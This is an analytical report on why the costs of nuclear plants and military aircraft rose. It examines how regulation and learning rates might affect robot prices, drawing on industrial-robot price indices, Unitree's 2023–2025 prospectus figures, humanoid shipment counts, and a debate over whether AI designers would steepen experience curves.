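Most research on nuclear costs is about France and the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built, and concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Costs in South Korea fell continuously. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, South Korea started with large imported reactors and later developed its own design. One utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the country's plants.

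Koomey and colleagues object that the data show rising costs from the 1970s onwards in almost every country except South Korea. South Korea's figures come from its nuclear utility, and nobody has independently audited them. Some of the early declines elsewhere came from small demonstration reactors, which are a poor guide to the cost of a modern plant.

They also object that Lovering's team used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. If a builder spends evenly and pays 7% interest, a 63-month project costs about 21% more than its overnight cost, and a 126-month project about 48% more. The longer French construction times would therefore have raised the full cost by about a fifth even if overnight costs had stayed the same. Lovering's team replied in *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) that their critics had confused several measures, such as the trend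 in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final costs.

Interest is unlikely to reverse the South Korean result, because the country has built its reactors faster than the global median since 1990. China is a second, weaker exception. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the saving there to replacing imports, since some Chinese-made pumps, tubes and cranes cost half as much as foreign ones. But costs have been roughly flat since the early 2000s, even though China has built dozens of reactors. This looks more like a one-time cut in cost than a lasting experience curve. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*, by one of the study's co-authors, calls the evidence "a very mixed picture".

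Nuclear costs don't have to rise. South Korea and China had experienced builders and stable policies, and they repeated their designs. France also had experienced builders and stable policies but kept changing the design.

### What drove costs up in the United States

American costs rose much faster. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115% from 107 plants, meaning that cost more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities built most, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Industry guidelines had assumed that costs would fall by about 6% per doubling.

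Some nuclear builders did cut costs as they gained experience. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that costs fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. Other factors raised costs by much more than this learning reduced them.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost items for one reactor design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These cover support for construction, such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant. According to a government cost database, indirect costs grew because of several connected problems: new safety rules kept changing the designs, crews had to redo finished work, and morale suffered.

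Work on site also became less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. According to interviews from the period, tradespeople were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, work areas were crowded, or crews got in each other's way. At two recent American projects, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

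Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. The true share due to regulation could be larger, because they counted some slowdowns caused by new documentation rules under research and development. But one design change, making the steel shell five times as thick, accounted for 70% of the increase after 1987. The building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so the 30% figure does not apply to nuclear power as a whole.

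Forsyth and colleagues modelled a well-run American plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost 74% more before interest and took 98 months to build, compared with 72 for the well-run plant.

| Comparison | Shares of the extra cost |
|---|---|
| Whole plant, 1976 to 1987 (Eash-Gates and colleagues) | Indirect costs 72%, direct costs 28% |
| Typical and well-run plants, by type of problem (Forsyth and colleagues) | Redone work 48%, low site productivity 30%, interest 18%, late supplies 4% |
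| Typical and well-run plants, by who caused it (Forsyth and colleagues) | Designers and managers 41%, construction subcontractors 26%, regulator 22%, equipment suppliers 11% |

The 22% attributed to the regulator depends on the model's assumptions, including one that the regulator was responsible for all rework caused by incomplete designs. It also leaves out any cost that regulation imposed on both plants. The American evidence therefore shows that safety rules mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show what the plants would have cost without them.

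### Military aircraft

Military aircraft have become more expensive too, although companies build them in factories. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) found that costs had outpaced inflation for every type of American military aircraft, including trainers and cargo planes. The causes included demand for stealth and lower weight, and regulations to protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) reports that RAND estimated the increase at 7% to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation.

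*The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production*, an older analysis in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the unit cost of American fighters grew by about 7% a year from one generation to the next, after adjusting for inflation and smaller orders. At that rate, cost doubles in ten years and rises almost eightfold in thirty. Costs rose similarly for other NATO fighters and, as far as analysts could tell, for Soviet ones.

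This is consistent with the wartime evidence that labour hours fall as a factory makes more of the same plane, because cost can fall within each model and still rise from one model to the next. If a new fighter starts at twice the cost of the old one and has a learning rate of 15%, production has to double more than four times to cancel the increase, for example from 10 planes to about 190. The United States bought 300 fighters in 1985 but only 66 in 2005, so later models had less chance to offset their higher starting cost.

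*Military Airframe Costs* (Younossi, Kennedy and Graser, 2001) concluded that new manufacturing technology could make airframes cheaper, but that the growing complexity of fighters might cancel the saving. Complexity alone doesn't explain why fighters have become more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites a 2009 study by the American defence research agency DARPA, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. A carmaker that adds expensive features can lose customers to a cheaper rival, while an air force has few suppliers and may value performance far more than price.

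A more expensive fighter jet may be a better bargain if it does the work of several older ones, and the same is true of a robot.

### Which causes could affect robots

The history of nuclear and military projects suggests four reasons why costs rise: rising requirements, few and changing designs, on-site labour, and rules that change during construction. These affect a mass-produced robot differently from its installation.

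Robots could also become more expensive if buyers demand stronger arms, better hands and longer battery life. Suppose these improvements add 10% to cost each year and the learning rate is 20%. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost still falls by 12% a year. If doubling takes three years, cost rises by 2% a year. Robots for armies, hospitals or disaster work could therefore become more expensive, as fighter aircraft have. This is less likely for warehouse robots, because a buyer who needs to move boxes can choose last year's model or a simpler machine.

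Design changes are already a problem for humanoids, as Tesla's repeated work on the Optimus hand shows. But a robot maker can correct a mistake in next month's production, while EDF built only four reactors of its last design. Frequent redesign may delay the fall in robot costs and make early units expensive. It would keep costs rising over the long term only if each new design sold in small numbers and made most earlier experience useless.

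On-site labour is more likely to raise the cost of installing a robot than the cost of the robot itself. If an installation takes $100,000 of skilled labour, wages rise by 2% a year after inflation, and the crew gets no faster, the same job will cost about $122,000 in ten years. A single error can also cause expensive delays. In a nuclear construction example from Forsyth and colleagues, a mistake in a drawing delays a component, the construction crew waits for it, and the owner pays for the idle time and extra interest. A wrong measurement in a robot cell could cause the same kind of delay on a smaller scale.

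Changing rules did so much damage to nuclear projects because construction took years, and the American regulator ordered design changes when builders were halfway through. A factory can make a robot in days, so a new rule would normally affect only later units. The exceptions are recalls and large automation projects that take a year or more. A recall to replace a $500 part in 100,000 robots would cost $50 million, though fixing a fault with a software update would cost much less.

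A mass-produced robot is therefore unlikely to become more expensive the way American nuclear plants did. Installation costs are at greater risk of rising that way, especially if each installation is a separate construction project with its own approval.

### Approving a product, a site or a change

Regulators can approve a product type once, approve every site where someone uses it, or approve every change to it. The same safety requirement can affect the cost curve very differently depending on which they choose.

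Type approval is a fixed cost that the maker can spread over all units. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million, they add $10,000 to each robot in a production run of 1,000, but only $10 in a run of one million. The burden therefore falls mainly on small companies and new designs.

Requiring safety approval for each site adds a cost that recurs with every new site. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and each site needs a $5,000 safety assessment for its one robot. After ten doublings, the robot costs about $2,150 but the assessment still costs $5,000. The total has fallen by 71%, compared with 89% for the robot alone, and most of what remains is the assessment. A warehouse with 100 robots could share one assessment at $50 per robot, so small users pay more per robot for site approval. Approval may get cheaper as local inspectors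 and installers gain experience.

Requiring approval for design changes can flatten the experience curve. If approving a new part costs $1 million and the part saves $50 per robot, the maker has to sell 20,000 robots to recover the cost. A company that sells 5,000 a year may keep the old part, even if the new one is also safer. Delays have a similar effect. In an extreme case, if a regulator allowed only a fixed number of changes each year, the total number of changes would only double between year 10 and year 20, even if cumulative production grew a thousandfold. If each doubling of design changes cut cost by 20%, cost would fall by 20% over that decade, instead of the 89% it would fall if design changes grew as fast as production.

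Regulators can limit this problem by specifying a result, such as the maximum force a robot may exert on a person's body, and leaving the design to the maker. They can also approve a range of design changes in advance.

### Drones, light aircraft and robotaxis

Consumer drones and light aircraft are at opposite ends of this range. The US doesn't require a type certificate for an ordinary small drone, and hobbyists don't have to register one under 250 grams. The Chinese company DJI sold its first Phantom, which had no camera, for $679 in 2013. In 2024 its Mini 4K, which has a stabilised camera, cost $299, about two-thirds less after inflation.

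An aircraft maker needs a type certificate before it can sell a new model, and further approval for significant design changes. The Cessna 172, a four-seat plane, cost about $9,000 in 1956, or roughly $100,000 in early-2020s dollars. By then, a new one cost more than $400,000, even though Cessna had built over 44,000 of them.

Certification explains only part of this difference. The newer Cessna has much better electronics, the company makes relatively few each year, and lawsuits over accidents contributed to a ten-year halt in production from 1986. Drones use chips, cameras and batteries that the phone industry had already made cheap. Regulators could also be lenient with drones because they are so light that a crash seldom kills anyone, but a humanoid weighing as much as a person is harder to exempt.

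Cheap drones also show that rules on use can matter more than rules on the product. America's general 2016 rules for small commercial drones require the operator to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, unless the regulator grants a waiver. If a $300 drone lasts 500 flight hours, the machine costs 60 cents an hour, while a pilot might cost $40 an hour. A rule requiring one supervisor for each robot would likewise cancel most of the saving from a cheaper robot.

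Robotaxis need approval for both the vehicle and the service. A company can put its self-driving system into an ordinary car that already meets federal safety standards, but it may still need permits to operate. California, for example, requires permits from its motor vehicle department and, for paid rides, from its public utilities commission. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may also need a federal exemption, and American law has traditionally limited these to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Such a cap can keep a product expensive even when each approval costs little, because the company must recover its development costs from fewer sales. If developing such a car cost $1 billion, a company that sold 2,500 a year for five years would have to recover $80,000 per car, compared with $800 if it sold 250,000 a year.

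### Current rules for robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It is mostly a system of product approval. The manufacturer assesses the risks, documents the design and applies the CE mark, and for most machines it can do this without an outside inspector.

The regulation is stricter about machine learning in safety functions. An outside body must assess a safety system that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot that uses a neural network to fold laundry may avoid this requirement if a separate conventional system limits its speed and force. The wording leaves it unclear whether a network that the maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving.

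Two other provisions matter for general-purpose robots. Self-evolving control systems must not cause a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which is hard to define for a robot that can learn almost any job. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification", physical or digital, also takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. A maker can therefore plan for software updates in its original assessment, but a customer who adds a cutting tool might need a new assessment.

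Conventional arms get approval in two stages. An arm without a tool usually counts as partly completed machinery, and the integrator then assesses the finished cell. The main international standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, likewise has one part for the robot and another for its application. Some of the work is repeated at every site because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a knife.

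Balancing robots don't fit the existing standards well. Cutting the power usually stops a fixed arm safely, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. An ISO working group has been writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a draft in 2025. Until a standard is in force, each maker has to make its own case that its robot is safe, and customers and inspectors have less to compare that case with.

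Employers who use robots must also follow workplace safety rules. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. Employers can comply with fences, light curtains or scanners that stop the robot when a person approaches. In some applications they can instead limit the robot's speed and force so that contact does no harm.

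Keeping robots away from people takes floor space as well as money. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing safety sensors, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. If a robot and its sensor need one second to detect someone and stop, the sensor must detect that person 1.6 metres away, plus an allowance for reaching and measurement error. For a humanoid that needs two seconds to crouch safely, the distance is 3.2 metres plus the allowance, and more if the robot might fall towards the person. A small workshop that could afford the robot might not have enough empty floor for it.

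### Accidents and the cost of safety

Companies that want lighter rules can point to the delays and redone work at American reactors, but weak safety can also stop a technology from spreading. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had withheld information, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating, so the accident did not stop the whole industry.

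The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made the problems of an already struggling industry worse. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the productivity of nuclear construction dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, as new requirements took effect. But Koomey and colleagues warn against blaming the accident for all the industry's problems, because 40% of American reactor cancellations happened before it.

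Mass production increases the damage a single fault can do. Grubler notes that design flaws in France's standardised reactors led to expensive repairs on every reactor in the affected series, including replacement of the reactor lids. A million identical robots could share a faulty joint or a dangerous software error, and a regulator might have to stop all of them at once.

This gives robot makers a financial reason to invest in safety. Suppose 10,000 robots each work 1,000 hours in six months, and each hour is worth $10. A six-month ban would cost their owners $100 million in lost work. Safety equipment at $2,000 per robot would cost $20 million, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a ban by more than 20 percentage points, even before counting injuries. A single manufacturer may still save the $2,000, because an accident with its robots could lead to a ban on every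 company's robots. A common safety rule prevents careful companies from losing sales to careless ones. Such a rule adds least to cost when it applies to the product and stays the same for several years.

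## What robots have cost so far

Design, unit size, customisation and regulation only suggest how robot costs might develop. Price records also exist, covering decades for industrial arms but only three years for Unitree's humanoids.

### Industrial arms

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, collects sales figures from nearly all makers of industrial robots. Dividing the value of sales by the number sold gives an average price. In North America, the average price was about $112,000 in 1990, $60,000 in 2005 and $53,000 in 2019. In 2019 dollars, those prices are about $219,000, $79,000 and $53,000, so most of the fall came before 2005.

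The average price of a robot can fall even if no robot gets cheaper. If buyers switch from large welding arms to small assembly arms, the average drops, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks this happened in the years before 2020. The world average also depends on which countries install the robots. In 2019 a robot cost about $50,000 on average in Germany, $32,000 in China and $22,000 in South Korea. According to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, China's share of new installations reached 59% in 2025. That large share pulls the world average down.

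To get around this problem, the federation used to publish a price index based on the list prices of two clearly defined robots, which five multinational makers reported each year. Between 1990 and 2005 these prices fell by 40% to 60%, depending on the country. By 2004 the robots also ran more than three times as long between failures as in 1990, and their accuracy had improved by nearly 70%. After adjusting for quality, the federation found that a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter as much as in 1990.

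The adjustment depends on some bold assumptions. The federation attributed 20% of a robot's price to the controller, 40% to mechanical parts that improve, such as drives and sensors, and 40% to parts that don't, such as the casing. It measured the improving parts by their payload, reach, speed and accuracy, and assumed that cost rose in proportion to these. It adjusted the controller's price using the American price index for computers. It then estimated what a robot of 2005 quality would have cost in earlier years.

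A made-up example shows how much the controller can affect a robot's quality-adjusted price. Suppose a robot cost $100,000 in 1990 and $50,000 in 2005, including $20,000 for the controller in both years, and that computers of a given power became 90% cheaper in between. A controller of 2005 quality would have cost $200,000 in 1990, bringing the whole robot to $280,000. The quality-adjusted price would then have fallen by 82% instead of 50%, even if the arm had not improved. Much of the measured improvement could therefore come from the computer industry rather than from experience in making robots.

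Economists have relied heavily on this index. Graetz and Michaels (2015) took their robot prices from it in *Robots at Work*, a study of how robots affect productivity, so their price series doesn't independently confirm the federation's.

World cumulative production of industrial robots roughly tripled between 1990 and 2005 (about 1.6 doublings) and again by 2019. The inflation-adjusted North American price implies a learning rate of about 48% for the first period and 22% for the second. The first rate is too high for experience alone to be a plausible explanation. Computers, sensors and motors also got cheaper over those 15 years, for reasons that had little to do with robots. The second rate is close to that of solar modules, but it partly reflects the shift to smaller robots.

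Quality may also have improved more slowly in later years. *Measuring Robot Quality*, by Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, compared two kinds of Japanese robot price index from 1990 to 2018, one adjusted for quality and one not. If the unadjusted price stays the same while the adjusted price falls by 20%, for example, the average robot must have become 25% better. The paper found that improvement slowed significantly in the last decade of the data. VoxEU's summary of the work, also titled *Measuring robot quality*, describes the slowdown only as "a possibility".

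Experience alone is unlikely to make industrial arms much cheaper soon, because the industry is already large. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and about 5 million were in operation. The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If manufacturers have made about 8 million robots so far, that forecast implies less than half a doubling of total production by the end of 2029. Even if each doubling cut the price by 22%, the price would fall by only about 10% over that period.

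### ARK Invest's forecast

In 2017 the American fund manager ARK Invest forecast that the average industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. That forecast was far too low. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the value of yearly installations at a record $16.7 billion. That is about $30,800 for each of the roughly 542,000 robots installed in 2024. The average would have had to fall 64% in one year to meet the forecast.

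ARK was relying on a very steep learning rate. Cumulative production only about doubled between 2017 and 2025, so even from the 2017 Chinese average price of $29,000, reaching $11,000 would have taken a learning rate of about 60%, well above the usual 5% to 40%. ARK published its learning rate without the raw data, so outsiders can't check which prices it used or how it counted past production.

A later newsletter, ARK Invest's *ARK Disrupt Issue 169*, contains a similarly weak comparison. In 2012 Rethink Robotics introduced Baxter, a collaborative robot, for $25,000. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley later suggested that they could produce a two-armed robot for $5,000. ARK concluded that, if Berkeley could scale up production, the cost of industrial robots had been falling by 20% a year. But ARK was comparing a selling price with a laboratory's projection, and neither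 machine was a typical factory arm.

ARK also expected lower prices to increase robot sales by 31% a year. Installations grew from about 400,000 in 2017 to just over 600,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year. Because the expected price cut didn't happen, these figures don't show how buyers would have responded to an $11,000 robot.

### Unitree's prices and production costs

Unitree's share offering in August 2026 produced the best public data on humanoid costs. The company's prospectus, *招股说明书* (宇树科技, 2026), gives unit sales, revenue and total production cost for each product line. Dividing production cost by unit sales gives the average cost of one robot. Production cost includes materials, labour and factory overheads, but not research or marketing.

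| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Production cost per humanoid (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin on humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Robot dogs sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Production cost per dog (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
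| Gross margin on dogs | 44% | 52% | 57% |

Unitree's humanoid prices fell by 72% in two years, but its production cost per robot fell by only 16%, from about $10,600 to $8,900 (at 6.9 yuan to the dollar), according to its prospectus. Second-hand reports had given a slightly smaller fall, from about $10,800 to $9,200. Unitree describes its unit costs as falling steadily, but the prospectus shows that they rose to about $11,600 in 2024.

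The average price of Unitree's robots fell by about 94,000 yuan between 2024 and 2025. Lower production cost accounted for 20% of the drop, and lower gross profit per robot for the other 80%. Between 2023 and 2025, lower production cost accounted for only 3% of the drop.

The learning rate depends on which of these series a forecaster uses. The table below includes only Unitree's own sales, and for robot dogs only those since 2023. It is not adjusted for inflation, because Chinese consumer prices barely changed over these years.

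| Series | Doublings of cumulative sales | Change | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid price, 2023 to 2025 | 10.1 | −72% | 12% |
| Humanoid production cost, 2023 to 2025 | 10.1 | −16% | 2% |
| Humanoid price, 2024 to 2025 | 3.8 | −36% | 11% |
| Humanoid production cost, 2024 to 2025 | 3.8 | −23% | 7% |
| Robot dog price, 2023 to 2025 | 3.4 | −21% | 7% |
| Robot dog production cost, 2023 to 2025 | 3.4 | −39% | 14% |

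The figures that start in 2023 are the least useful. Unitree sold only five humanoids that year, all first-generation H1s, a full-size model. Humanoids for sale were so scarce that it could charge about eight times what they cost to make, and Unitree warns in its prospectus that the price and margin are not comparable with later years. Starting from five robots also inflates the number of doublings. The 412 humanoids sold in 2024 account for more than six of the ten.

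In May 2024 Unitree launched the smaller G1, which costs less to make than the H1 and soon outsold it. That shift in sales lowered the average price and production cost, whether or not either model became cheaper to build. Part of the 7% learning rate for production cost may therefore reflect smaller robots instead of better manufacturing. Unitree also cut its prices in 2025 because more competitors had entered the market.

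Shared parts bias the result in the other direction. Unitree's humanoids use some of the same components as its robot dogs, so the company had a lot of relevant experience before it sold the first H1. People close to the company told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the H1 was essentially a robot dog standing on two legs. If we count dogs and humanoids together from 2023, Unitree's cumulative sales doubled less than twice in 2025, and the same fall in humanoid cost gives a learning rate of 13% instead of 7%. Adding the dogs sold before 2023 would raise the rate further.

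The robot dogs are probably better evidence than the humanoids, because Unitree has made them for longer and in larger numbers. The 14% learning rate for their production cost is probably too low. If Unitree had sold 5,000 dogs before 2023, for example, the rate would be 20%. Prices fell more slowly than production costs for the dogs but faster for the humanoids, so a forecast based only on prices would have underestimated progress on dogs and overestimated it on humanoids.

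Unitree's gross margin across all its products was also unusually high, at 60% in 2025, compared with 38% at UBTECH and 41% at Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker. UBTECH and Leju have less room to cut prices without cutting costs.

### What the parts cost

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production cost in 2025, up from 73% the year before, while direct labour fell from 12% to 8%. Direct labour cost per robot sold, counting both humanoids and dogs, fell from about 2,800 yuan in 2024 to 1,900 in 2025, even though a larger share of the robots were humanoids. Unitree attributes the fall to larger volumes, more standardised work and more practised staff, much as Wright did for aeroplanes. Fully automating assembly would directly save at most the remaining 8%, so larger savings have to come from the parts.

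Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in June 2026 that the parts of a G1 cost $8,976. They examined the robot's design, talked to manufacturers of every component and checked the prices with buyers and sellers. At a pre-tax price of $27,300, that would leave Unitree a gross margin of 67%. They had also heard of deals well under $20,000, which would cut the margin to 55% or less.

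This outside estimate may be a little high, since the average Unitree humanoid cost about $8,900 to produce in 2025, including labour, overheads and the larger H1s. Still, the two figures are close enough to make a production cost of around $9,000 believable.

The same team estimates that actuators, the motorised joints that move the limbs, make up 50% to 70% of a humanoid's parts cost. For the G1 that would be roughly $4,500 to $6,300. If the share is 60%, halving the cost of the actuators would cut the total parts cost by 30%, while making all the other parts 10% cheaper would cut it by only 4%.

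Many of the parts were already cheap when humanoid production began. China has more than 3,000 suppliers of drone components, and in 2024 it assembled 31.3 million vehicles, about 41% of them electric or plug-in hybrid. Both industries had already scaled up production of motors, batteries, motor controllers and position sensors. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese components can cost 20% to 40% less than Western ones, and that the motors Unitree makes for itself can cost as much as 60% to 70% less.

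This head start explains how the first H1s could cost only 73,200 yuan each, but it also limits how much humanoid makers can still gain from their own growth. Around the time of the 2016–17 boom, drone makers shipped about 6.4 million drones in a year, which contained about 26 million motors at four per drone. The 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 contained about 1.5 million motors at 40 per robot. Humanoid joints need stronger motors than drones do, so only some of the experience carries over. But for the features the two kinds of motor share, even very fast growth in humanoids adds little to cumulative production.

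### How many humanoids companies have shipped

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a fourth.

| Organisation that made the count | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
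|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000, Chinese makers only |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid. Some companies sell robots with two arms and a head on a wheeled base, and some sell small models for education or entertainment. Totals also depend on when a robot is counted. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* puts Unitree's 2025 humanoid shipments at more than 5,500, excluding wheeled models, while the prospectus records 5,215 sales. Both figures can be correct, because a robot can leave the factory in December and appear in the accounts in January.

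Estimates of China's share also conflict. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that IDC counted more than 19,000 humanoids for China, or 77.9% of the world total. Koetsier, also citing IDC, gives China 95% of the market. The lower figure may cover robots delivered to customers in China, and the higher one robots from Chinese companies, wherever they were shipped.

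The growth estimates don't match either. IDC's 432% increase implies about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, while Counterpoint's increase of nearly 300% implies about 5,500. So IDC's count is higher than Counterpoint's for 2026 but lower for 2025.

These disagreements have a fairly small effect on cost forecasts. The gap between 19,100 and 30,000 is about two-thirds of a doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, an error of that size in cumulative production would change the predicted cost by about 14%. An error in the learning rate itself can easily change it more.

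In the latest count, Counterpoint puts humanoid shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). At the third-quarter pace, companies would ship about 64,000 humanoids a year, roughly a tenth of the number of industrial robots factories install. Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, had about three-quarters of the market in the first half of the year.

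Optimus has no selling price to record yet, because Tesla has no outside customers for it and doesn't expect any until around the end of 2027. In August, Tesla was making several hundred robots a week. If that meant 300, the rate was about 16,000 a year, less than 2% of the production line's planned capacity. Output would have to double about six times to reach full capacity, which Musk expects to take at least another year.

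### Who buys them, and how many do paid work

Unitree built its business by selling to researchers and hobbyists. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe its G1 as the leading platform for humanoid AI research and report that Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds of G1s. These customers want a robot to experiment with, so their purchases show little about whether it can do a job more cheaply than a person.

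The customer base has started to widen. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reported more industrial use in the first half of the year. DIGITIMES attributed most of the third-quarter growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. A robot that greets theme park visitors may earn money, but customers pay partly for novelty, which could wear off as humanoids become common.

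Far fewer robots do ordinary physical work. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that in 2025 Unitree shipped at most about 250 humanoids to industrial pilots or deployments, about 5% of the humanoids it sold that year. They found one company with 30 G1s at work and several with five or six. The robots mostly carry light boxes and bins, and people control most of them remotely. No comparable count exists for the whole industry in 2026, so nobody knows how many of the 38,000 humanoids shipped this year have replaced paid labour.

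The same team calculated that a G1 moving bins in a warehouse can already cost less than a worker at $30 an hour, even with a remote operator controlling it all the time. They assumed two shifts a day, a two-year life with no resale value, and an annual service contract at 15% of the price. At $27,300, the robot and its service contract would cost about $17,700 a year. Two shifts a day for 250 days come to 4,000 hours, but the G1 has to cool down for 5 to 10 minutes after every 10 to 15 minutes of work. If it works 60% of the time, the machine costs about $7.40 per working hour, before integration costs.

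The operator costs more than the robot. Paying the operator an assumed $12 an hour, including during cooling breaks, adds $20 to each working hour and brings the total to about $27. Halving the price of the robot would save less than $4 of that, and a G1 that didn't overheat would save about $11. Software that let one operator look after four robots would save $15.

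## What changes when AI designs the robots

People designed almost all of the robots in these price records. If AI takes over the engineering, costs could drop once and then keep falling at the old rate (a level shift), or each doubling of production could cut costs by a larger percentage than before (a slope change).

### A one-time drop or a steeper curve

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) applies ordinary experience curves to a future in which AI directs robot factories. A reader objected in the LessWrong comments that the curves should depend on intelligence, because a superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice, and so should need fewer doublings of production to halve a cost.

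One of the authors replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot built, and so reach any given cost after building a tenth as many. But the advantage would stay tenfold, so after a sudden drop in cost the old learning rate would return.

This reply assumes that an AI learns a fixed multiple of what people learn from each robot, and that further improvement gets harder at the same rate for both. The reader's view requires either that the multiple keep growing or that human engineers get stuck at a cost that AI can get below. The author asked why a tenfold advantage should grow to more than a thousandfold. The reader answered that this happens whenever one side stops improving and the other doesn't.

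If ten-year-olds built robots with their wealthy parents' money, they might never make one that works, or never get the price below some very high level, even if they built ten times as many robots as skilled designers. This example supports a cost floor that depends on the designer's skill, but it doesn't show that more skilled designers have a steeper cost curve above that floor.

The reader also pointed out that modern engineers, using physics and precise measurements, can build a rope bridge for 100 men at the first attempt, and guessed that ancient builders needed about a thousand failures. Avoiding those failures is a large saving, but it happens only once. After both groups had a working bridge, they might find it equally hard to make the next one cheaper. The engineers also have a reliable theory of how ropes carry loads, while robot makers have no equally good theory of how long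 a soft fingertip will last.

The reader gave firewood as an example of a plateau. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until people mechanised logging. Nobody has price records to confirm this, but if it is right, the plateau ended because of a new technology rather than more practice with axes.

The reader predicted that data on carmakers would show different slopes at different companies. The author also expected differences, but thought they would fade over a long enough period.

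By the end the two positions were fairly close. The author accepted that AI could keep moving down a curve where people had stalled. AI might also find better ways to organise research, as people did with the scientific method, and gain an advantage of perhaps 10,000 to one. If that advantage arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve.

### Trials per robot

The disagreement is easier to judge with one more symbol in the experience curve. Let k be the number of useful design trials that engineers get from each robot built, with k = 1 for human engineers. Then

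c ∝ (ky)^(−α)

where y is cumulative production and α = 1/(γd*), as in the McNerney model of design complexity. A constant k multiplies cost by k^(−α) at every volume and leaves the learning rate alone, as the author argued. As with Unitree's quicker prototyping, the size of the cut depends on the design:

| Trials per robot | Cut in cost if γd* = 3 | Cut in cost if γd* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 54% | 21% |
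| 1,000 times as many | 90% | 50% |

AI could change the slope by simplifying the design. Reducing γd* from 3 to 1.5 would raise the learning rate from about 21% to 37%. The slope would also change if k kept growing. If k doubled with every doubling of production, cost would fall as y^(−2α), and the learning rate would again be 37%. But after ten doublings, each robot would have to yield 1,024 times as many useful trials as at the start. Computing power for simulated tests might grow that fast for a while, but the number of useful trials is unlikely to do so indefinitely.

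The author estimated that with a tenfold advantage, doubling production would multiply effective experience by 20. This assumes that AI can also learn ten times as much from robots built before it took over, perhaps by reviewing old test records. If it learns faster only from new robots, the first doubling would multiply effective experience by 11. The next table uses this more cautious assumption and starts from a design with γd* = 3.

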